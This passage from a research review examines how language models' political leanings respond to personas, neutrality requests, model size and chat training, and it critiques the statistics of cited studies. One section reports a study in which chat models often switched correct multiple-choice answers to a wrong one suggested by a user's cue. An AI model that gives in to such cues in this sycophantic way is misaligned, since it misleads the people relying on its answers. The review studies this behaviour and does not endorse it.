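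They also found that models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative user (correlation +0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). A limit on how far left a model can go would produce this pattern, as would noise in the defaults, through regression to the mean. The defaults were only a few points apart, so even modest errors could matter. With six models, a correlation of 0.80 has a p-value of about 0.06.

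Scores on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire scored here from −2 (left) to +2 (right), show how much models with similar defaults can differ:

| Model | Default | Conservative user | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | +1.81 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | +1.54 |
| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | +0.62 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 started in almost the same place, but GPT-5 moved two and a half times as far. GPT-4o stayed left of the midpoint on this test, although it had moved closer to Republicans than to Democrats on the survey questions.

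The models' default answers may also be tailored to an assumed user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user wasn't introduced, the models named the answer Democrats preferred 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive user and 19% for the conservative one. When asked who was probably asking, they usually described a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Introducing the user as a university researcher barely changed the answers.

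Models can be wrong about why they behave as they do, so their accounts don't establish that they were trying to please an imagined academic. But a bare multiple-choice question may contain a cue, in which case the measured default is partly a response to it. The left lean would still be real when models are asked that way, though it might be smaller in an ordinary conversation with someone who doesn't sound like a pollster.

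### Asking for neutrality

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested a target instruction, a request for political neutrality, in a study of how Americans perceive models' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked people to judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). They collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

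The models' default slant differed between companies. People saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in those from Elon Musk's company xAI. The average slant of Google's and DeepSeek's models was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Asking for neutrality significantly reduced the perceived left slant, particularly among Republicans. Harrison describes a neutral answer from one of Google's models that included strong arguments for and against the death penalty and a statement that the states remain divided. People thought the neutral answers were better and trusted them more.

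These average effects don't show whether the instruction pushed any single model past neutral. By default, OpenAI's models slanted the most, while Google's and DeepSeek's had almost no average slant. If an instruction lowers every model's left slant by the same amount, it will push Google's and DeepSeek's models past neutral first. If it instead moves each model toward neutral, their average scores should hardly change.

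An average close to neutral can also hide slants that cancel out across topics. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall gives three models' answers on whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. People judged the answer from Alibaba's Qwen as quite left-slanted, the one from Google's Gemini as neutral and the one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted. A neutrality instruction that worked here would move Qwen's answer to the right and Nova's to the left. That would be a true crossover, but an average over all 30 questions would hide it if Nova leans left on most of the others.

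The neutral point also depends on who is judging. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. In a later run with models released by late summer 2025, Hall reports that Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats and independents did, and that Democrats saw it in only three of five models. An answer that a Republican considers neutral may therefore look slightly right-wing to a Democrat, and the two may disagree about whether an instruction that moves a model to that point removed a bias or introduced one.

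When models were instructed to be neutral, their answers were more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", so the same instruction that lowers a slant score may raise a hedging score. This is a drawback on some questions. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

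In 2026, the Washington Post tested several companies' chatbots with political questions designed by researchers. The test measured the share of answers that gave only a left-leaning argument, only a right-leaning one, or both. All of the chatbots leaned left, including Grok, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers and both sides in 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning argument in 43% and both sides in 57%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

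Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Bućan and colleagues placed the same version slightly right of center on economics. The results are compatible, because their questionnaire also put Grok on the progressive side of social issues, but a reader would label Grok left-leaning from the Post's test and slightly right-leaning from the economic questions. An instruction to "argue from the left" would amplify the first lean and oppose the second.

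A company's description of its model can be an even worse guide to its political slant. The right-wing platform Gab says its model, Arya, was built on conservative principles, but The Decoder reports that Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

The Post's results don't measure defaults, though, because its system prompt contained five instructions about form. The models had to write no more than 30 words, write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, leave out any mention of the prompt, and give "the essay" no title. A critic of the audit ran the questions again on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removed these instructions in stages. These are the shares of left-only answers:

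| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's audit | 80% | 43.3% |
| Re-run with the same prompt | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without the whole system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the five instructions mentions politics, but together they more than doubled GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers and more than quadrupled Claude's. The word limit contributed to this, because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. The critic suspected that the word "essay" also encouraged models to argue one side, but the differences in the comparisons that tested this were within the margin of error.

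The two models responded more similarly than the table suggests. Between the condition without a system prompt and the Post's audit, GPT-5.5's share rose by 46 percentage points and Claude's by 34. In log-odds, the increases are 2.05 and 2.01. With so few questions, some of that agreement must be luck. But the instructions seem to have pushed both models by about the same amount from different starting points, and there is no sign of a reversal.

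The last row differs in its questions as well as its prompt. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed questions on which one side's supposed position has little support, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The rule is reasonable, since a model that opposes wars of conquest isn't taking a partisan side, but it left few questions. The published percentages are consistent with five answers to each of 19 questions, so Claude's 0% doesn't rule out a small share of left-only answers on a wider set.

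The re-run shows that the Post's percentages don't describe how these models usually answer political questions, but it doesn't show that the prompt caused the slant. A tight word limit explains why an answer would give only one side, but not why that side was nearly always the left. In the Post's audit, at most 3.3% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only the right's side. Unbalanced questions may account for some of this, but when a model has to leave something out, its answer also shows which argument it puts first. Some real uses, such as spoken replies and short summaries, have similar length limits.

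The critic's own follow-up supports this reading. Mentioning both sides is a weak test of neutrality, because a model can present both arguments and still endorse the same party's policy every time. The critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the final set of answers for any preference between the sides. GPT-5.5 had presented both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but 72.6% showed some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 100% and 29.5%.

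These judges come from the same companies as the models they judged. They usually agreed with each other, and the critic checked samples by hand, but Hall warns that models often rate the political bias of a text differently from how Americans perceive it. The finding that GPT-5.5 leans further left than Claude Opus 4.8 is more reliable than any of the percentages, because it held in every condition and under both scoring methods.

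### Limits on human rights

Political personas can also change which government actions a model accepts. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, either in normal times or during an emergency, and translated them into seven more languages. Eleven models wrote a one-paragraph response to each scenario, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

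By default, Samway and colleagues gave the models no system prompt. In two other conditions, they used a single sentence to tell the models to be "a staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. They define steerability as the difference between a model's highest and lowest average scores, which in practice is the difference between its scores under these two personas. In English, steerability averaged 3.10 points out of a possible 4.

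Google's open model Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default score, at 2.27, so it usually rejected restrictions on rights. It was also the most steerable. When given the persona of a defender of government authority, it scored close to 5 and accepted almost every restriction. Claude Sonnet 4 was the least steerable and scored 2.4 with the same persona.

Judging by the defaults alone, Gemma might have seemed one of the models most likely to resist. Samway and colleagues found no apparent correlation between default and steerability, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found a strong one. Their measures differ, since one adds up movement in both directions and the other follows a single direction from the default. Gemma's low default left more room for one persona than for the other, because its score could rise by 2.73 points but fall by only 1.27.

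Claude's resistance is harder to reconcile with the questionnaire results. In Bućan and colleagues' test, the extreme authoritarian persona moved all seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, past the midpoint to the authoritarian side. The newer version of Claude or the length of the persona, which was up to 250 words, could explain the difference. The answer format may matter more. A model that must choose a label such as "agree" cannot add conditions or objections, and Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how steerable models are. Samway and colleagues let the models explain themselves, so Claude could adopt the persona and still reject a particular restriction. Giving the same models the same persona in both formats would test this.

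The language of the prompt can also change a model's lean. GPT-3.5's average endorsement of restrictions was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The scale's midpoint is 3, so the government-authority persona would push against this model's lean in Spanish and strengthen it in Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 was less steerable in English than in Romanian or Chinese, although English was the most steerable of the three languages on average. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training may be less effective outside English. If so, an English test would underestimate how far the persona can move it in other languages.

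## Model size and model generation

Developers often release a language model in several sizes under one name. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model leaned left by default on a news task and the largest leaned right. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarize sets of news articles. Each set covered a single event and contained equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. A classifier, a separate model trained to label political text, then estimated how much of the output leaned each way. Some results are below, in percent. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

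| Model | Left | Center | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1 | 6.5 | 39.4 | −14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48.3 | 4.1 | 47.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0 | 8.2 | 47.8 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.6 | 5.5 | 48.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6 | 22.3 | 51.1 | +24.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4 | 21.1 | 37.5 | −3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1 | 9.3 | 65.6 | +40.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7 | 19.9 | 49.5 | +18.8 |
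| Llama 3 70B | 38.2 | 5.3 | 56.4 | +18.2 |

Relative to an even split between left and right, the smallest Qwen model leans left by default and the largest leans right, so an instruction to give conservative sources more weight would oppose the smallest model's default and amplify the largest's. Google's Gemma 3 also crosses the even split as size increases, though its smallest model is close to even. Llama 3's default changes little with size, but its models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so a difference between releases could hide an effect of size.

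Qwen's change of sign is less certain than it looks in the table. Of the 181 events in the dataset, 75 have exactly one article from each side. If the test used about 75 events, the standard error of each gap could be as high as 11 points. The smallest model's gap would then be 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the 39-point difference between the smallest and largest models would be about 2.7 standard errors. So there is fairly good evidence that Qwen's lean changes with size, but weaker evidence that it changes sign.

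The classifier adds some doubt about the sign of the gap. It found little centrist content from any model (4% to 22%), which Huang and colleagues attribute to the models. A classifier that seldom labels anything as centrist would give the same result. If it also tends to mistake neutral text for right-leaning text, every model's measured gap is too high, and the true crossing point is at a larger size or doesn't exist. A constant error of this kind would not affect the differences between sizes.

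Huang and colleagues also tried four prompts that asked for fairer summaries, but only on mid-sized models. The prompts' effects varied between model families, although they led to summaries that mentioned fewer of the people and organizations named in the articles in all three families. These results don't show whether a fairness instruction would push a small Qwen model and a large one in opposite directions.

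### A left lean that grows with size

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern using the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares a voter's answers to 38 policy statements with political parties' positions. Seven open models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to each statement, in German and English.

A model's score summarizes its answers as the average position of the seats in an imaginary parliament, where each of five parties gets seats according to how well the model agrees with it. The parties' positions follow their seating order in the Bundestag: −1 for Die Linke, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD. Every model scored left of zero. The average score was −0.09 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, −0.14 for those with 32 billion and −0.22 for the largest. Size made the lean stronger without changing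 its direction, so the instruction "argue from the left" would amplify the default of all seven models.

With only seven models, the effect of size is hard to separate from other differences between them. The two largest are both Llama models, and the two in the middle, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, are both trained to reason before answering. But the pattern holds within Llama 2 and within Llama 3, which is better evidence that size matters.

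A low score on this scale can also have several causes. A model that agreed only with the Greens would score zero, and so would one that agreed equally with all five parties. A model that answered at random would usually score close to zero, because random answers match every party about equally often. Larger models might therefore appear more left-leaning partly because they answer more consistently. Small models can be erratic. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) put political questions to 43 models and shuffled the order of the possible answers. Most models gave largely the same answers, and the exception was Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest. Shuffling the options for Exler's seven models would show how much of their size effect comes from inconsistent answers.

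### The task can reverse the lean

Llama 3 models leaned left on the Wahl-O-Mat and right in the news summaries, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The exact releases may differ, but the tasks differ much more. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a model states whether it agrees with a policy, while in a summary it condenses what other people wrote. A model with no tendency to agree with right-leaning articles could still produce a right-leaning summary if it kept more sentences from them, perhaps because they were more vivid or easier to compress.

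The two instruments also define "left" differently. The news classifier was trained on labeled news articles, and the dataset's publisher ratings describe American media. The Wahl-O-Mat score depends on the platforms of German parties in one election. Larger models could be more left by one definition and less left by the other, so the two size trends don't contradict each other.

Aldahoul and colleagues found reversals of this kind within a single study. They asked models how they would vote on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, decide 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice, and answer 46 survey questions as a voter. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse.

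The instruction to play a voter probably matters less than the questions. When Aldahoul and colleagues dropped it from the survey prompt, the models' answers still agreed fairly well with the original ones (average kappa of about 0.7 for the 33 models that usually took a stance). But they did not compare the roles on identical questions, so a model's idea of how a member of Congress votes could still explain part of the difference.

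### Do larger models move further?

A larger model could have the same default as a smaller one and still respond more strongly to an instruction. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of characters, such as a retired Olympic athlete or a parent who works in computational linguistics. Each model answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as each character, then answered them again with "left leaning libertarian" or "right leaning authoritarian" added to the description.

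The shifts below are changes in a model's average position after the label was added. The default is the model's average position across unlabeled characters, not its position when it plays no character. Positive numbers mean a move to the economic right or toward authority.

| Model | Economic shift, left-libertarian label | Economic shift, right-authoritarian label | Social shift, right-authoritarian label |
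|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2.83 | +1.59 | +1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −1.77 | +5.55 | +6.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.74 | +4.52 | +3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.02 | +4.67 | +7.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.90 | +5.20 | +6.87 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.68 | +1.42 | +2.66 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.12 | +1.82 | +1.83 |

The right-authoritarian label opposes the models' usual left-libertarian lean, and it moved every model in the stated direction. In both families with two sizes, the larger model moved further, much as Hakim's brevity prompts shortened the answers of large models more than those of small ones. The difference between sizes is large on the social axis. On the economic axis, it is large for Qwen but tiny for Llama, whose 70B model moved 4.67 points and whose 8B model moved 4.52.

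Larger models also varied more between unlabeled characters. Bernardelle and colleagues divided the political map into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one character. Coverage was 14% for Qwen2.5 7B and 37% for Qwen2.5 72B. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 35% in the smaller model to 49% in the larger one. Larger models seem to pick up more from a description, whether or not it mentions politics.

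Bernardelle and colleagues warn against treating this as a general law of size, because they compared only two families and developers may train the small and large versions differently after the initial text-prediction stage. They also tested GPT-5.1 on 100 characters, and it moved in the stated direction under both labels, further under the right-authoritarian one. This test helps check whether the pattern is limited to open models, but it doesn't measure the effect of size.

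### A left-wing label that moved a model right

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the left-libertarian label moved the 72B model to the economic left but the 7B model to the right. It moved the 7B model further right than the right-authoritarian label did.

One possible reason is that "libertarian" usually suggests support for free markets in American politics, and a small model might give the word more weight than "left leaning". The model's answers on social questions became slightly more libertarian, by 0.40 points, which fits this explanation. Repeating the test with "left leaning" alone would be an easy check.

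With 200,000 characters, the standard error of the small model's shift is only about 0.002, if the characters count as independent. Chance variation between characters is therefore no explanation. But an earlier study gives a strong reason for caution. Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models using Synthetic Personas*, had tested the same four small models with the same collection of characters. These are the economic shifts under the left-libertarian label in the two studies:

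| Model | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four signs differ between the two papers, although each of the eight shifts is significant at the 0.1% level. The significance tests show only that each result would hold for more characters in the same set-up, but a reader of either paper alone would have thought the direction was certain.

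The two studies' set-ups differed slightly. The 2024 study used the label "left libertarian", without "leaning". For the 2025 study, the researchers also tidied the descriptions, translated the non-English ones into English, and used software that blocked any output except the four permitted answers. Any of these changes, or a difference that neither paper mentions, might have affected the results. If the 2024 figure for Qwen2.5 7B is right, the small and large models moved in the same direction and there was no crossover.

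The 2025 study partly tested the effect of wording. The researchers rephrased the main prompt in three ways for 20,000 unlabeled characters, which moved Qwen2.5 7B's average economic position by about 0.2 points, far less than a shift of 2.83. However, they did not rephrase the prompts in question, which contained the labels. The right-authoritarian results are more reliable because all four small models moved right and toward authority in both studies.

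### Successive releases

Newer releases don't always respond differently. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size and came out five months apart, and Bernardelle and colleagues found similar shifts in both. In the table above, the two models' shifts are around five points and differ by at most about half a point.

Defaults can also move a little between releases. Exler and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Llama 3 at two sizes and found the newer models about 3 percentage points further left on average. This is too weak to support a trend, because it comes from two pairs of models and is smaller than the effect of translating the statements between German and English, which changed a model's score by an average of 3.5 points.

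### A rule-heavy prompt on three OpenAI models

The clearest claim that an instruction reverses between generations concerns accuracy. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three ways of presenting the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One gave a model only the problem. The second asked it to think step by step. The third told it that it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and set rules, including a ban on any common sense or real-world knowledge not provided in the problem. These are the percentages of correct answers:

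| Model | Problem only | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 100 problems | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| gpt-4o, 100 problems | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| gpt-5, same 100 problems | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| gpt-5, 1,317 problems | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

The rules worked better than step-by-step prompting on the two older models and worse on gpt-5. Khan argues that the rules stop a weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions but force a stronger one to read ordinary language too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-5 took this to mean two years old, but with the rules it added two years to one and got three.

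This would be meaning 3 of "opposite directions", a gain in accuracy for one model and a loss for another, but the result depends on what the rules are compared with. Compared with the bare problem, which is the default, the rules raised accuracy by 7 points on gpt-4o-mini and 9 on gpt-4o, and made no overall difference on gpt-5. Only the ranking of two prompts reversed, as in Aamir and Bin Adil's comparison of plain and emotional objections.

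The gpt-4o half of the reversal is also statistically weak. The rules led by four problems out of 100, and Khan describes four problems that the rules got right and step-by-step prompting got wrong, so none went the other way. An exact McNemar test, which counts only the problems on which one prompt succeeded and the other failed, gives a p-value of 0.125, the chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way. Khan's breakdown of error types implies a less favorable split, because two of the errors under the rules were of types that never occurred with the step-by-step prompt. If step-by-step prompting solved those two problems, the split is six to two and the p-value is 0.29.

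The evidence for the gpt-5 half of the reversal is much stronger. On the full benchmark, gpt-5 solved 31 more problems with step-by-step prompting than with the rules, and the p-value is below 0.01 however the errors overlap. But the Gail–Simon test for the reversal gives a p-value of about 0.06, even with the more favorable split for gpt-4o. Running the two older models on all 1,317 problems would probably settle whether the reversal is real.

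The rules stopped helping even though gpt-5 still had room to improve. It got 79 of the 1,317 problems wrong both without instructions and with the rules, but only 48 wrong with step-by-step prompting.

Khan's scoring may have favored the rules slightly. The rules told the model to write "Final Answer:" before its result, and the scoring software looked for those words first. If they were missing, it took the last number in the response, so an unmarked "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" would count as 40. Khan says the software read over 99% of responses successfully, but one misread answer in 100 is a quarter of the rules' lead on gpt-4o. On gpt-5 the prompt with the rules lost, so any such advantage can't explain that result.

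The literal-reading explanation is less certain than the gpt-5 scores. It is based on three errors under the rules in the 100-problem sample, and some of the examples are flawed. In one, a sequence begins 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and Khan marks 17 as the wrong next term and 18 as the right one. The differences between the terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the pattern gives 17. The answer 18 follows from the rule stated in the problem, but that rule doesn't fit the numbers. In the phone example, Khan gives the model's final answer as 12, but the quoted reasoning gives 15.

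It is also unclear which model "gpt-5" was. Khan gives its identifier as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, which is dated October 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The date may be a mistake, or Khan may have tested a different model from the one released. Until someone repeats the experiment with a verifiable identifier, it is safer to treat the result as a comparison of three OpenAI models than as a finding about GPT-5.

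Khan suggests using the rules if a model scores below 90% on a set of test problems and the simple prompt if it scores above 95%, but three models are too few to locate such thresholds. The evidence is even weaker for Khan's claim that the benefit of rules peaks in mid-range models, because the gains of 7 and 9 points on the two older models differ by only two problems.

### Old instructions on new models

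In their advice on switching to a newer model, developers often assume something close to Khan's explanation: an instruction corrected a habit that the old model had and the new one doesn't. OpenAI's warning about "Be concise" on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's advice about final checks on Opus 5 both fit this pattern.

Newer models don't always need fewer instructions. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as less wordy than its predecessor and Opus 5 as wordier again, so a developer who deleted a brevity instruction when moving to Opus 4.7 might have to restore it for Opus 5.

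The companies rarely publish data with this kind of advice. To interpret a change, readers need figures for both the old and the new model, each with and without the instruction. Suppose "be concise" cuts an old model's answers from 400 words to 200 and its successor's from 220 to 120. The instruction removes 100 words from the new model's answers instead of 200, and a slightly smaller share of the text. A developer who only runs the old prompt on the new model sees answers fall from 200 words to 120 and may conclude that the instruction has a stronger effect, when the answers are shorter because the new model's default is shorter.

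The remedy depends on whether the model's default length or its response to the instruction has changed. If the new model's default length is already about right, the developer can delete the instruction. If the default is still too long but the model follows the instruction too strictly, a milder wording or a target length makes more sense. The developer can tell the two cases apart by running the new model once without the old instruction on a fair sample of users' questions.

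## Base models and chat models

Comparing a chat model with its base model should show how the extra training changes defaults and responses to instructions. The comparison is complicated because a chat model treats "Answer in about 150 words" as a request, while a base model treats it as text to continue. Lines like this often appear on exam papers, so the base model might continue with another question, the number of marks available, or an imaginary student's essay.

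An instruction can still change what a base model writes, because it is evidence about the kind of document the model is continuing. If short answers usually follow "Be concise" in the training text, a base model will tend to write a short answer after it. But the effect depends on what tends to follow the instruction, whether or not that text complies with it. "Please keep politics out of this thread" might make political text more likely, if people mostly write it in threads where others keep bringing politics up.

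Length is especially hard to compare. Chat training teaches a model to stop when its reply is complete, whereas a base model may finish an answer and continue with a new question or an unrelated web page. Its word count may then depend mainly on the output limit the researcher sets.

### Making the comparison fair

One way to get an answer from a base model is to write a prompt that it would naturally continue with one. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Rozado put a randomly chosen phrase before each question and another after it, such as "I select the answer:". Even so, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the chat models'. When Rozado repeated the test without the closing phrase and with some other settings changed, 60% of the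 base models' responses were invalid.

A phrase like this can produce an answer that doesn't mean much. Rozado had a language model match each response to one of the permitted answers, then checked a sample by hand. In that sample, the automated and manual matches agreed for 93% of the chat models' responses but only 56% of the base models'.

Another approach is to put sample questions and answers before the real question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models did not reply "yes" or "no" to a bare question, so their responses could not be scored without examples. The examples show a base model the format, but their content can also affect its answer. If most of the sample answers are left-wing, the model may continue the pattern. Giving the chat model the same examples makes the prompts equal, but then its answers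 no longer show how it behaves without them.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave exactly the same text to the base and chat versions of five models. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. Instead of waiting for a written answer, they took whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability. They then counted how often the cue turned a correct answer into the wrong one it suggested:

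| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 |

Chat training seems to have made four of the models far more suggestible and Qwen less so. But these are counts rather than rates, and they include only questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. A base model that gets fewer questions right in this format has fewer correct answers for the cue to change. This could explain part of the difference, but it could hardly explain Llama's ratio of more than 500 to one.

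Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, instead gave each version the format that suited it. Base models received plain text, while chat models received prompts in a *chat template*, the fixed arrangement of markers that separates a user's message from the reply. The questions described a dispute between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Because chat models often refuse such questions, their prompts also included a sentence that acknowledged both sides and asked for a choice anyway. The prompts therefore differed in content as well as format, although Bladon and Bent report that the results held without the added sentence.

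They also measured the total probability each model gave to the two permitted answers, "A" and "B". For six of the seven base models the total was at least 99%, but for Mistral's it was 0.04%. Mistral's apparent preference was therefore between two answers it would almost never give. A researcher who recorded only which answer was more likely would have missed this.

Most of the base models had little preference for or against China. Chat training shifted all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. An instruction to side with China would therefore have a strong lean to amplify in Qwen's chat version but almost none in its base version. It is less certain that the direction of the shift is linked to the developer's region. Six of the seven shifts fit that pattern,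 but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight, and Qwen was the only chat model that ended up clearly pro-China.

The name "base model" is not always reliable either. The base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had strong preferences that chat training reduced, so Bladon and Bent suspect that its initial training included instruction-style data. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen chat models to filter Qwen2.5's initial training data and write some of it. This may be why Qwen's base version followed misleading cues so often.

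### Base models near the political center

On the Political Compass Test, Rozado's chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. The base models scored close to zero, which suggests that chat training created the left lean. However, most of the base models' results were indistinguishable from randomly chosen answers.

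As on the Wahl-O-Mat, random answers pull a score toward the center. If a model's real position is −4 but half of its recorded answers are random, it will score about −2. Rozado thinks the base models' answers canceled each other out rather than being consistently moderate, and calls the result suggestive but inconclusive. The lean could have come from the base models' training text and become visible only once chat training made the answers coherent.

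A follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), supports this possibility. Three of its four measures used free text. Rozado compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified the models' policy recommendations, and rated how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures. Base models leaned slightly left on all three, and chat models leaned further left. On the fourth, a set of questionnaires, the base models were again near the center. Rozado warns that incoherent text may have weakened the base models' lean on the free-text measures too.

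*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in models' training data and those the models expressed on eight policy issues. The texts used to train base models contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the data used in later training. A correlation can't show which stage of training caused the lean, but it makes it unlikely that chat training was the only cause. If base models do lean slightly left, "argue from the economic left" amplifies the average lean of both base and chat models, and any difference between them is in size, not direction.

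### One pair of Llama models

A model's average lean can hide large differences between topics, and this seems especially true of base models. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam gave each model 84 unfinished sentences about contested policies, historical events, science and everyday matters, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is".

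The base model usually took a side, but not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be a right and that government diversity programs were a good idea, but also that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. When a sentence began with the name of a political organization, the model's continuation sounded like that organization's publicity, and for the American Civil Liberties Union it switched to writing as "we".

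The chat model wrote overviews instead. It called abortion a complex subject and listed arguments for and against. It described Medicare for All as a proposed reform. The two versions gave similar advice about steak. Tam describes the chat model's text as neutral on all 84 prompts. Ratings by independent judges would strengthen this claim.

These examples suggest that the base model leans left on abortion and right on Medicare for All, but they can't establish it, because each sentence was completed only once and another run might produce a different completion. If it does lean this way, an instruction to argue from the left would amplify the first lean and oppose the second.

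Tam also examined the numbers inside the models, called *activations*. Tam had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the chat model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Positive scores along this direction mean Republican. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the chat model's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39.

This narrowing doesn't necessarily show that chat training reduced partisanship. Because the direction comes from the chat model, Tam cautions against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions. The chat model's average score was also on the Republican side, at 0.17, although its text was neutral. Tam attributes about two-thirds of that score to a constant reflecting the average congressional tweet, and much of the rest to a formal, list-like style. Prompt format could also have contributed to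 the narrowing. If the chat model received its prompts in a chat template, all 84 ended with the same markers, which would make the activations at that point more alike.

### How easily can partisan text return?

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used 12 prompts and altered the models' activations directly as they wrote. Strengthening a feature associated with attacks on President Biden made the base model call government diversity programs a joke, while strengthening one associated with progressive advocacy made it call them a moral imperative. The chat model described the programs neutrally both times. The paper did not test partisan cues in the prompt, such as a user's party or an instruction to argue for one side.

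Tam concludes that chat training leaves partisan information in the model but stops it from affecting the text the model writes. An earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), suggests that some of the effect remains. Tam pushed the same chat model's activations in both directions along the whole partisan direction and got opposite stances on some topics. For example, the model called Medicare for All a nightmare for taxpayers when pushed right and more equitable when pushed left. The effects were not fully predictable, since a push to the right still produced text against repealing Obamacare.

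The two papers are compatible if the chat model needs a stronger push than the base model. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, altering the whole direction changed the partisan score by 12 points, while altering either policy feature changed it by less than 1.5.

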